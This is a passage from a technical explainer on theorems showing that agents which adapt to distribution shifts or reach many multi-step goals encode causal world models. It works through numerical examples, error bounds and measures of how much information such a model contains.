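To find the probability that X is 1, the tester announces that X will be forced to 0 with probability q and otherwise left alone. X is then 1 with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). At q = 0.2 this is 0.64 and the agent still guesses 1, but at q = 0.5 it is 0.4 and the agent guesses 0. The best guess switches when 0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.5, at q = 0.375. The tester doesn't know the 0.8, but sees the switch at q = 0.375 and solves p × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5 to get p = 0.8.

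The same method works for other decisions. Let g be the advantage of the agent's initial choice over an alternative under the shift the tester wants to study. The tester mixes this shift with an intervention that fixes every variable in the utility function at values where the alternative is better, by an amount h. The tester can read h from the utility function. The two choices are equally good when (1 − q)g = qh, so

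g = h × q / (1 − q)

In the guessing game, h = 1 and g = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, the difference between being right 80% of the time and 20% of the time.

The expected utility of each decision is linear in q, so as q increases, an optimal agent never returns to a decision it has abandoned. Richens and Everitt estimate the switching point by drawing values of q at random between 0 and 1 and counting how often the agent makes each decision. With 1,000 draws, the typical error in this example would be about 0.015 in q and 0.02 in the recovered probability. A tester with an optimal agent could use fewer questions by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the switch, which would locate it to within 0.001 in ten questions.

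### Finding an arrow and its direction

The paper's appendix works through a task with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, X and Y, that both affect the utility. Richens and Everitt suggest thinking of X and Y as diseases and the decision as whether to give pain relief. They leave the quantities as symbols, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose giving the drug has a utility of −3 for a patient with neither disease, −1 with X only, +2 with Y only and +4 with both. Withholding it always has a utility of 0.

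First, the tester removes X from every patient, and the doctor withholds the drug. The tester then mixes this shift with one that leaves every patient with Y only, where the drug is worth 2. The doctor starts prescribing when the two shifts are mixed equally (q = 0.5), so the drug must be worth −2 on average when nobody has X. Without X, the drug is worth −3 to a patient without Y and +2 to a patient with Y, and these average −2 only if 20% of patients have Y. The tester repeats this for the three other ways of making one disease present or absent in every patient.

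| Shift | Doctor's decision | Mixed with | Switches at | Average value of the drug | Recovered frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has X | Withhold | Everyone has Y only | q = 0.50 | −2 | Y in 20% of patients |
| Everybody has X | Prescribe | Everyone has X only | q = 0.75 | +3 | Y in 80% |
| Nobody has Y | Withhold | Everyone has Y only | q = 0.50 | −2 | X in 50% |
| Everybody has Y | Prescribe | Everyone has X only | q = 0.75 | +3 | X in 50% |

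Changing X alters how common Y is, but changing Y makes no difference to X, so the arrow runs from X to Y. In the ordinary population, 40% of patients have both diseases, 40% have neither, 10% have only X and 10% have only Y. These are the same figures as for the fan and the vent, so complete records of who had which disease would not have revealed the arrow's direction.

The list of variables has to include every common cause. If an unlisted gene caused both diseases and neither affected the other, all four frequencies in the table would be 50%. The tester would correctly find no arrow between X and Y, but would wrongly conclude that the diseases occur independently. Richens and Everitt rule this out by assuming that the chance variables include all common causes. The agent has to adapt when these variables change, even if it doesn't observe them all.

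### Working back from the utility

With more variables, the tester starts with those that affect the utility directly and works backwards. Suppose that in the guessing game X depends on another variable, Z. X is 1 with probability 0.9 when Z is 1, and with probability 0.4 when Z is 0. The agent scores nothing for Z and can't see it. The tester recovers 0.9 and 0.4 by forcing Z to each value and finding the switching points. When the tester leaves Z alone, the switching point gives a probability of 0.8 that X is 1, as before. The only unknown is the probability z that Z is 1, and 0.9z + 0.4(1 − z) = 0.8 gives z = 0.8. The tester could then look for the causes of Z in the same way.

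To find a variable's parents, the tester changes one candidate at a time while holding the others fixed. A candidate is a parent if changing it alters the variable's probabilities for at least one setting of the others. Because the others stay fixed, the tester can't mistake an indirect cause for a direct one. When a variable has more than two values, a local intervention can merge all but one of them, which again leaves a single unknown. Some variables, such as a harmless symptom that helps the doctor diagnose a disease, matter only because the agent sees them. For these, the tester hides everything from the doctor except the symptom at the end of the chain and studies how the doctor responds to it.

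### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. In the guessing game without Z, a regret of at most 0.05 allows either guess whenever q is between 0.344 and 0.406, because the two guesses do almost equally well there. The tester's estimate of the probability that X is 1 could then be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. Halving the regret roughly halves this range.

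Errors also build up as the tester works backwards, and they can become large when a variable has little effect. To find z, the tester divides by the difference Z makes to the probability of X, which is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. An error of 0.04 in the probability of X becomes an error of 0.08 in z. If Z changed the probability of X by only 0.05, the same error would become 0.8 and the estimate would be useless. The error is still proportional to regret when regret is small enough, but how small it must be depends on the weakest effect in the chain.

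To recover the graph, Richens and Everitt have the tester calculate a range for each probability. The tester draws an arrow from a candidate parent only if changing that parent shifts the range so far that it no longer overlaps the old one. This graph has no false arrows, and it omits a true one only if the effect is about as small as the error caused by the agent's regret.

An online walkthrough, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, identifies three further assumptions in the proof for imperfect agents, though its author says they might follow from the stated ones. The agent must choose without randomizing, its regret must be small for each possible observation, not only on average, and the points where it switches decisions must be shifted versions of the optimal ones, with no switching back and forth.

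These matter little in the guessing game. The agent may behave erratically at weights between 0.344 and 0.406, but it guesses correctly at all others, so the share of weights at which it guesses 1 must fall within that range. The tester also hides everything from the agent for most of the procedure, which leaves only one situation in which the agent can have regret. The gap in the proof is more serious for tasks with many possible decisions, where an erratic agent could switch among several that are nearly as good as the best.

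Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables. They chose the direction of the arrow, the probabilities and the utilities at random. Their simulated agent picked at random between the two decisions if both were within the regret bound, and otherwise made the better one. They measured regret as a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. When the bound was 30% of that difference, the method still found the correct graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the direction. Errors in the graph and the joint probabilities appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret.

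This is encouraging, but the simulated agent was an easy case. Its errors fell at random on both sides of the true switching point, so they partly cancelled when the researchers averaged over many draws. An agent that always switched late could push the estimate to the edge of the allowed range, and more draws would not correct it. The experiment also had only two variables, so it shows little about how fast errors build up along a chain.

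### How restrictive the assumptions are

"Almost all environments" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so someone who drew the probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of drawing one. But people don't choose goals that way, and many goals include things that the agent's decision can't influence. Suppose the guessing game also adds a bonus point whenever a variable W is on, whatever the agent guesses. W affects the utility, but changing W never changes the best guess, so we can learn nothing about W from the agent's policies. This exception has measure zero only because the theorem treats every entry in the utility table as free to vary separately.

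The agent must also adapt to a very large set of shifts, namely every mixture of local interventions on the chance variables. If 20 two-valued variables all affect the utility directly, checking each variable under every setting of the others means finding about 10 million switching points. These are queries to the agent, separate from the experiments a learner would need to discover the model.

A smaller set of shifts may be enough in particular cases. Half the shifts in the table are unrealistic, because a doctor can cure diseases but can't give them to everyone. With the numbers in this example, cures alone would have been enough. The tester could mix the ordinary population with one in which nobody has either disease, and find that the drug is worth 0.5 on average in the ordinary one. The ordinary population could then replace the "Y only" population in the other mixtures. As before,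 the tester would find Y in 20% of patients after curing X, and X in 50% after curing Y. If Y caused X, curing X would not affect Y, so 20% of patients would have had Y before the cure. An average value of 0.5 would then require 125% of patients to have X, which is impossible, so the arrow must run from X to Y. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that adapt to fewer shifts generally reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

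A more basic objection is that someone has to tell the agent about the shift. In the guessing game, the agent sees nothing but changes its guess as q rises, so it must learn q from outside the environment. Real agents usually have to detect changes through their own sensors. Richens and Everitt reply that being told only makes the task easier, because an agent that can cope without the information could also cope with it, by ignoring it. The harder task therefore requires any knowledge that the easier one does.

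That answer is persuasive for agents that infer the shift from what they see, but weaker for agents that adapt afterwards by trial and error, which the definition of a policy oracle also allows. A doctor who moves to a new ward could give the drug to some patients at random and learn from the results. The tester would recover the same graph from the doctor's eventual decisions, but some of the information would have come from the new ward. To show that the agent already had a causal model, the tester has to prevent this kind of retraining, and Richens and Everitt exclude it when they draw their conclusion about agents.

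The theorem also limits what any learning algorithm can achieve with given data. For example, an algorithm that learns only from the inspector's records of the fan and the vent can't guarantee good predictions of how one device will respond when someone interferes with the other. For that, it needs further assumptions or data from the changed workshop.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) instead starts with a causal model and shows how to plan with it when shifts are unknown. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision process in which the agent has incomplete evidence about the state. In this framework, the agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the shifts that may have occurred. The value of the best plan over a finite horizon keeps the mathematical form that standard POMDP methods rely on, so those methods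 still apply. An agent with a causal model can therefore plan for a shift it hasn't been told about, but it has to track more possibilities.

### Decisions that change the environment

The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the utility through the environment. The four-button machine violates this assumption because a press changes the components, which determine the score. The theorem excludes ordinary Markov decision processes for the same reason. It would cover a spectator who bets on whether A will come on after someone else presses a button, but not the agent that presses it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks because they thought the restriction mainly served to simplify their proofs.

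Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. In their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), they give an algorithm and an example in which an agent scores 1 for matching a variable A. The agent's decision affects another variable, B, which may affect A. The tester holds B at 0 so that the decision can't influence it, then finds the switching point as before. The agent switches when the tester forces A to 1 with probability q = 2/7, which implies that without this forcing A is 0 with probability 0.7. When B is held at 1, that probability is 0.1, so B affects A.

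The algorithm now allows the decision to affect the environment, but the tester must already know which variables the decision directly affects and the probabilities for each of them. The tester must also know all the arrows among those variables, their other parents and whatever the agent observes. The decision must also affect the utility directly. The workshop algorithm uses an optimal agent, and an earlier short version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress.

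Some extra information about the decision's effects is needed. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe an agent that controls a sprinkler and scores points for wet grass, less a penalty for using the sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass from 20% to 90% on one lawn and from 5% to 75% on another. Only the increase affects the decision, and it is 70 percentage points on both lawns. Forcing the grass to be wet or dry removes the difference between the lawns, and reversing its state turns both increases into equal decreases. An optimal agent would therefore make the same decisions on both lawns under every mixture of these interventions, and nobody could tell from its decisions which lawn it was on. Restricting the proofs to unmediated tasks simplifies them, but it also excludes cases like this one.

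For a single press of the four-button machine, the tester would have to supply the whole transition function before starting, because every component responds directly to the button. The algorithm could add only how the settings before the press were distributed and related to one another. It is more useful when a decision directly affects only a small part of a large environment. It also helps when several agents share an environment, because the tester can fix the policies of all but one, treat the decisions of those agents as chance variables and learn the rest of the model from the remaining agent. Ceriscioli and Mohan then use that model to calculate the best policies for the other agents.

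Changing the agent's goal would distinguish the two lawns. If the agent scored only for grass that was wet while the sprinkler was on, less the same penalty, the value of switching the sprinkler on would depend only on the 90% or the 75%. The tester could then recover that figure from a switching point. If an agent can take on new goals, a tester can therefore identify effects of its actions that adaptation to shifts alone leaves undetermined.

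## Recovering transition probabilities from an agent that reaches multi-step goals

A tester can also keep the environment fixed and change the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent does reasonably well at a wide range of multi-step goals, a tester can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one covers agents whose actions change their surroundings, so it applies to the four-button machine. The tester needs to know the machine's states and buttons, but not its transition probabilities.

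### Goals with alternatives

In this theorem, a sub-goal is a set of acceptable states and actions together with a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, such as "eventually have everything off and press button 1, then have A on at the next step". If A stays off, the agent fails the whole sequence and can't try again. A composite goal is a list of such sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A robot that is likely to fail at the repair should look for the engineer, so its choice is evidence of how likely each option is to succeed.

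The depth n of a composite goal is the length of its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every composite goal up to depth n, meaning that it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best policy. It also assumes that the agent sees the state and never chooses at random. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. The noisy version of the machine qualifies because any press can lead to any of the 16 states.

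### Betting on a count

Suppose everything is off and the agent presses button 1. Under the rules, each component has a favoured setting, which it takes 90% of the time. The usual result is that all four components take their favoured settings, which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The tester doesn't know this probability and wants to recover it.

The tester describes ten attempts at pressing button 1 while everything is off, and offers the agent two ways to succeed. It can press button 1 immediately and then get the usual result in at most k of the ten attempts, or press button 2 immediately and then get it in more than k. The first press only marks which option the agent has chosen. The agent can always turn everything off again eventually, and there is no deadline, so it can complete all ten attempts, but it can't influence their results. The number of usual results therefore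 has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 65.6% of the time.

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 76% | Button 2 |
| 6 | 47% | 53% | Button 2 |
| 7 | 73% | 27% | Button 1 |
| 8 | 91% | 9% | Button 1 |

The best policy switches buttons at k = 7, so the tester estimates the probability as 7/10. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 66, giving an estimate of 0.66. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median of the count, which is always close to the number of attempts times the probability.

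The tester reads only the agent's first press, so the agent doesn't have to carry out the attempts. For a goal involving 50 attempts, about six questions are enough to find the threshold at which that press changes, because each question halves the range of possible thresholds. The machine's transition function has 1,024 entries, so recovering all of them takes roughly 6,000 questions.

The first press also stops the agent from learning during the test, because it commits the agent before the agent sees the result of any attempt. To choose well, the agent must already know whatever it needs to about button 1. The doctor in the previous section, by contrast, could have moved to a new ward and experimented before settling on a treatment.

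### How wrong the estimate can be

An agent with a nonzero failure rate δ may pick the worse option when the two are nearly equal. At k = 6, the worse option succeeds about 0.89 times as often as the better one, which is too low for an agent with δ = 0.1, so that agent must still switch at 7. An agent with δ = 0.2 could switch at 6, and the tester would then estimate 0.6.

Richens and colleagues turn this leeway into a general bound. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

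√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to set it up and one for its result, and the first press takes another, so a goal with 50 attempts has a depth of 101. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound is then 0.075. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires a depth of 5,557, or 2,778 attempts. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. If an agent is only guaranteed to succeed a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9), a depth of 901 gives the same bound of 0.075.

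The bound is loose because its proof uses an inequality that holds for any distribution, and ignores that the count approaches a bell curve over many attempts. If we use the bell curve instead, the error for δ = 0.1 and P near 0.5 is at most about 0.015 with 50 attempts and 0.01 with about 80. Richens and his co-authors derive a sharper result of this kind for low failure rates and deep goals, in which one part of the error scales as δ/√n and the rest as 1/n.

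The bound is zero when P is 0 or 1, as it always is in the deterministic version of the machine. If every state in that version is reachable from every other, a single attempt determines each entry exactly, because one of the two options is impossible. Goals of depth 3 are enough, and the agent's failure rate can be anything below 1.

### Transitions too rare to show

For P = 0.01, again with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the tester can't distinguish the transition from an impossible one. Even an optimal agent wouldn't reveal it, because a 1% event has about a 60% chance of never happening in 50 attempts. The agent therefore does best to bet on "at most zero" from the start, and it never switches. The tester would have to ask about at least 69 attempts to detect the transition.

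The noisy machine has many transitions like this. After any press, one next state has a probability of 65.6%, four have 7.3% each, six have 0.81% each, four have 0.09% each, and the last, in which every component breaks its rule, has 0.01%. To detect the last one, the tester would need to ask questions covering roughly 6,900 attempts.

Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that sometimes fail or can only reach goals of limited depth need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. This is a serious gap for one use they propose, extracting an agent's model to check whether its plans are safe, because many accidents are rare. Some accidents are also irreversible, which violates the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other.

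Part of the gap comes from how the tester asks the question. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every composite goal of the given depth, so the tester can also compare a rare result with a run of common ones. For example, the tester could make the agent choose between getting one of the 0.81% results on a single attempt and getting the usual result r times in a row. The chance of a run is 0.97% for r = 11 and 0.64% for r = 12, so an optimal agent switches to the rare result at 12. This places the rare result's probability between 0.64% and 0.97%, at a depth of only 25. The method works because regret is relative, so choosing the worse of two unlikely options counts as much as choosing the worse of two likely ones. The tester would still miss some transitions, but only those rarer than any run of that depth.

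### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound doesn't cover goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result of an action. Given any set of target states, such an agent takes the action most likely to lead to one of them. Even if it makes the best choice for every possible set from every starting state, its choices don't rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

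The proof uses a machine whose buttons all do the same thing. Every button is then an optimal choice, whatever the probabilities are. Someone who sees only the agent's choices cannot rule out such a machine, and so cannot rule out any value for a particular probability.

Those choices still carry some information. If the agent presses button 1 when the goal is to turn everything off, button 1 is at least as likely as any other button to achieve that. Harwood and colleagues show that even a policy that maximizes reward over a single step provides information about the environment as a whole, as long as the agent might start in any state.

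To turn comparisons into numbers, the tester needs a known quantity to compare with. In the previous section's guessing game, which was also a one-step decision, that quantity was the probability q of forcing X to 0, which the tester announced and could adjust. With multi-step goals, the tester adjusts the threshold on the number of successes instead.

### Testing the method on agents that break the assumptions

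Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on records of random actions, from 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length.

They used a simpler version of the algorithm, in which the tester has the agent choose between two runs of results. In our machine, the choice might be between getting the usual result ten times in a row and missing it k times in a row. Ten usual results in a row have a 1.5% chance. Three misses in a row are more likely (4.1%) and four are slightly less likely (1.4%), so an optimal agent switches to the ten usual results at k = 4. The tester then solves P¹⁰ = (1−P)^3.5 and gets P ≈ 0.675, close to the true 0.656.

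With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Increasing the maximum depth to 600 reduced the error for the agents trained on 10,000 steps only to 0.031. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average regret was no more than 0.04. The theorem's bound falls at the same rate.

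The theorem guaranteed none of this, because the agents violated its main assumption. At every depth and length of training, they had a regret of 1, the worst possible, on some goals. Small errors can produce a regret close to 1 when goals consist of long runs. For example, an agent that bets on 60 heads in a row from a fair coin, when it could have bet on 50, has about a thousandth of the best possible chance of winning.

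The method probably succeeded because the agents had explicit models. Each agent estimated the transition function from its training records and chose the best policy under that estimate. Its choices therefore fitted its model, even when they turned out poorly, and the tester recovered that model. Most of the remaining error would then be in the agent's model, which would explain why deeper questions soon stopped helping. The experiment shows that a tester can recover an existing model without looking inside the agent. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model learns one anyway.

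A later theorem covers agents that do well only on average. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers all the bets about counts, for every transition and every threshold, and assumes only that the agent's regret averaged over them is at most r. With m attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities is then at most

t/√m + r/c

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Here c = 4γ/(1+2γ) and t = √((1+2γ)/(1−2γ)), and we may choose any γ between 0 and ½. For an average regret of 0.04 and γ = ¼, the second term is 0.06. It doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows, and because c is always below 1, no choice of γ brings it down to the average regret. Greater depth therefore can't compensate for failures as it does in the original theorem. This makes sense, because an agent that gives the wrong answer at 4% of the thresholds can shift an estimate by 0.04,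 however many thresholds there are.

### New goals and new environments

Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals. For example, if the office robot that carries coffee and mail knows how often it loses each item, it can plan for any goal, such as delivering the mail or getting rid of everything it is carrying. It needs to know whether spilling the coffee makes it drop the mail, or the reverse, only when someone changes the environment by putting a lid on the cup.

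The example depends on one variable affecting another within a single time step. The four-button machine has no such effects, so we can also recover its wiring from an agent that reaches enough goals, except for effects too weak to detect.

Nayebi describes what the tester recovers in terms of Pearl's hierarchy, which ranks causal questions as associations, interventions and counterfactuals. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the tester can use the recovered model to answer interventional questions, which are about P(s'|s,do(a)). The model is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether A would have come on this time if the agent had pressed a different button. The 2024 theorem also reaches the level of interventions, but it covers interventions on the environment's variables, whereas here the interventions are the agent's own actions.

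Whether adapting takes strictly more knowledge also depends on how many goals the adapting agent has. In the sprinkler example, an agent with one fixed goal could adapt perfectly to every shift and still not reveal which lawn it was on, while an agent that could take on new goals would reveal it. So when actions affect the environment and the goal is fixed, each ability can require knowledge that the other doesn't. The original comparison holds for agents that can adapt to changes whatever their goal.

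### From encoding a model to having one

Richens, Abel and colleagues summarize the result of *General agents need world models* as "Agents = World models" on their conference poster, but the paper claims only that the policy encodes a model, and nothing deeper about what the agent knows.

Even so, the policy in this theorem contains much more than the card listing which button to press in each of the 16 states. A card that answered all the tester's questions about 50 attempts would need a line for every transition and every threshold, which is more than 50,000 lines. If the answers for each transition switched only once, we could shorten the card by listing only the threshold where they switched. Dividing those thresholds by 50 gives an approximate transition function. It would be hard to deny that the card contains a model of the machine, but someone could look up answers on it without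 knowing that the numbers were probabilities or being able to plan.

The paper also claims that a sufficiently general agent must have learned its model, and that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. The theorem doesn't establish where the model came from, so a designer could have built it in. It also doesn't rule out model-free training, which adjusts a policy directly without first building a model. If such training produces a general agent, the theorem implies that the policy will contain the same information as a model, so the training can't avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment works.

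A tester in an unfamiliar environment can't calculate the agent's failure rate δ, because δ compares the agent with the best possible policy, and how well that policy does depends on the transition probabilities the tester is trying to find. The tester therefore has to assume that the agent is competent or test the recovered model directly, by pressing buttons and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

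### Agents that randomize or can't see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The tester must now know the probability that the agent presses each button first, and looks for the threshold at which button 1 becomes more likely. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin to choose between the two options would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and the tester would learn nothing from it. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the bound on the error rises from 0.075 to 0.12.

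Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, so transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent far less general than the original theorem assumes. A bet about ten attempts is a composite goal with 1,024 alternative sequences, one for each possible order of results, and the number doubles with every further attempt. For agents that don't randomize, the goal needs only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures, as in the simpler algorithm from the experiment. The guaranteed error then falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original bound's 1/√n.

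The third extension, in which the machine is covered so that the agent can't see any of its components, is harder to interpret. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds, with the same bound as for agents that randomize. After its first press, the agent can press buttons at random, and because there is no deadline, it will eventually make all its attempts, even though it can't tell when it has. Its only real decision is the first press, and to get that right it still needs to know how likely the usual result is.

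Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains that it depends on how we define the goals. The goals refer to the machine's true state, so the agent can reach one without knowing it. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because pressing buttons at random would no longer be the best policy.

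Nayebi defines goals by observations instead. Different hidden workings can then produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance doesn't generally reveal the transition function. Nayebi proves that if an agent has low average regret when predicting what it will observe after a given series of actions, its memory must distinguish between past experiences that lead to clearly different predictions. This resembles Wentworth's result that a regulator has to remember what it has learned about the state, but it doesn't require the agent to be optimal.

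Harwood and colleagues object that the goals in the original theorem feel "unnatural", and point out that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Nobody is likely to ask a robot for a particular result in at most 32 of 50 attempts, and an agent could be very good at ordinary work but bad at goals like this. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be enough, but leave identifying them to future work. Until someone finds such a set among ordinary tasks, we can't infer from an agent's success at ordinary work that its policy contains an accurate model. Harwood and colleagues begin with a more familiar agent that maximizes a single reward, and ask how much its policy reveals about the environment.

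## Measuring how much information a model of the environment contains

To judge how much a policy reveals about an environment, we need to know the total amount of information in the environment's dynamics. The button machine is small enough that we can count this directly. In the deterministic version, each of the 64 combinations of state and button leads to one next state, and specifying that state takes 4 bits, one for each component. A complete lookup table therefore takes 64 × 4 = 256 bits.

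An agent needs far fewer bits if it knows that each component depends on only two components, one of which may be itself. For each component, there are four buttons and four joint settings of its pair, which makes 16 cases with 1 bit each, or 64 bits for all four components. The agent also has to know which pair each component depends on. There are six possible pairs, so this takes log₂6 ≈ 2.6 bits per component, or about 10 bits for the whole graph. The total is about 74 bits. This counts a few machines more than once, because a rule that ignores one of its inputs fits several graphs, but correcting for that would lower the total by only 0.03 bits.

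The wired description is so much shorter because the lookup table repeats itself. Whether pressing button 1 leaves A on when B is off doesn't depend on C or D, but the table lists the answer four times, once for each setting of C and D. The difference grows quickly with the number of components. For a machine with 20 components, four buttons and two inputs per component, the lookup table would take about 84 million bits, and the wired description about 470.

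### Why probabilities need a stated precision

If the agent knows that each component takes its favoured setting 90% of the time, the noisy machine also takes 74 bits, because the agent only has to learn which setting is favoured in each case. If the probabilities could be anything, the transition function has 64 × 15 = 960 free numbers, because each of its 64 rows contains 16 probabilities that add up to 1, so the last follows from the other 15. In general, an environment with n states and m actions has nm(n − 1) free numbers. Given the wiring, the machine has only 64 free numbers, one for each case.

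Because an exact probability can have infinitely many digits, we have to choose a precision before converting these numbers into bits. One option is to start from the error we can accept. Suppose every entry in the transition function must be within 0.05 of the truth. Each entry is a product of four component probabilities, and the product's error is at most the sum of their errors, so knowing each component to within 0.0125 is enough. Forty evenly spaced values give this precision, so each probability takes log₂40 ≈ 5.3 bits. The 64 probabilities then take 341 bits, or 351 with the graph. A more efficient code might need fewer, and the rate-distortion function gives the minimum for a chosen average error.

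The amount of data can also determine the precision. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the bits that describe the model itself. Suppose an experimenter presses each button 100 times in each state and wants to send the 6,400 results to a colleague who already knows the starting states and the buttons. Without a model, the results take 4 bits each, or 25,600 bits. The experimenter could instead send a model first, followed by the results in a code that uses log₂(1/p) bits for a result with probability p. If the model has the true probabilities of 90% and 10%, each component takes an average of 0.47 bits per press, and the results take about 12,000 bits in total.

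Stating a probability more precisely lengthens the model but shortens the encoded results. For a probability near 0.5 estimated from 100 observations, rounding to steps of about 0.17 minimizes the total length. Stating the rounded probability takes 2.5 bits, and the rounding lengthens the encoded results by 0.7 bits on average. Steps of 0.01 would take 6.6 bits and could shorten the encoded results by at most 0.7 bits on average.

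With N observations, the best step size is proportional to 1/√N, because the sampling error in an estimated probability is about that large. Each probability therefore takes about log₂√N = ½log₂N bits. *Data Discovery Using Lossless Compression-Based Sparse Representation* (2021) credits this rule to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen.

With 100 visits to each combination of state and button, each of the 960 numbers in the full table takes 3.32 bits, for a total of about 3,190. In the wired model, four states provide evidence about each probability, so N is 400 and each probability takes 4.32 bits. The 64 probabilities take 277 bits, or 287 with the graph. The wired model is therefore less than a tenth as long, even though its probabilities are more precise.

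| What the agent already knows about the machine | What it has to specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 256 settings | 256 |
| Deterministic, two inputs per component | 64 settings and the graph | 74 |
| Two inputs, favoured setting 90% of the time | 64 favoured settings and the graph | 74 |
| Two inputs, same unknown noise level throughout | 64 favoured settings, the graph and one probability | 82 |
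| Two inputs, any probabilities | 64 probabilities and the graph | 287 |
| Nothing about wiring or probabilities | 960 probabilities | 3,190 |

The last three rows use the ½log₂N rule, which includes only the part of the description length that grows with the data. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a more exact measure, the parametric complexity of a model. To calculate it, we find the highest probability the model could give to each possible set of results, add these up and take the logarithm. For the machine, this gives about 2,160 bits for the full table and 300 for the wired probabilities. The full table is much shorter than the simple rule suggests because 16 probabilities that must add up to 1 have less room to vary than 15 independent ones. The wiring still makes the description about seven times shorter.

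Counting parameters is an even worse measure of how much an agent knows when its model is a neural network. If a network represents a probability as the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other leaves the probability unchanged, so the two weights hold only one number's worth of information. Classical MDL theory assumes that different parameters always give different predictions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, drop this assumption and prove that a model's description length grows as λ log n, where n is the number of observations and λ is the model's learning coefficient. In the classical case, λ is half the number of parameters, which gives the usual rule, but λ is smaller when many settings of the weights give nearly the same predictions. The team also compressed language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that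 models with a higher estimated λ tended to be harder to compress.

### Entropy and the shortest program

The counts so far treat every machine of a given type as equally likely. More generally, an agent may start with a probability for each possible machine, and the entropy of that prior distribution is the average number of bits it has left to learn. For example, an agent that knows the machine is deterministic and that every rule is either "exactly one of the pair is on" or "both are on" would need 1 bit for each combination of component and button, or 26 bits with the graph. If the machine followed some other rule, the agent would still have 26 bits to learn but would end up with the wrong model.

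Entropy is also hard to use for continuous quantities, because the usual substitute, differential entropy, depends on the units. If a probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its differential entropy is 0 bits, but the same probability written as a percentage has a differential entropy of 6.6 bits. Harwood and colleagues avoid this problem by using mutual information, which doesn't depend on the units.

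The Kolmogorov complexity of a table is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, and it needs no prior. If every component came on under every button when exactly one of its pair was on, a very short program could print the 256-bit table. But a counting argument in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer than one in 1,000 of the 2²⁵⁶ possible tables has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the table itself.

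The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the program has to print. The choice of language is therefore unimportant for a huge dataset, but the fixed number could easily be larger than the 74 bits we are trying to measure.

There is also no general way to compute the length of the shortest program, because we would have to know which of the shorter candidates run forever. Any working program gives an upper limit, but a lower limit is much harder to prove. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system has a threshold such that we cannot prove within the system that any particular string needs a program longer than that. Finzi and colleagues put this threshold at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, so we can't hope to prove that a large model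 has no short description.

Kolmogorov complexity also counts noise as information. A program that prints the 6,400 results from the noisy machine would need about 12,000 bits just to record which components happened to break their rules, although those bits don't help the agent predict the result of the next press.

### The smallest model that still predicts everything

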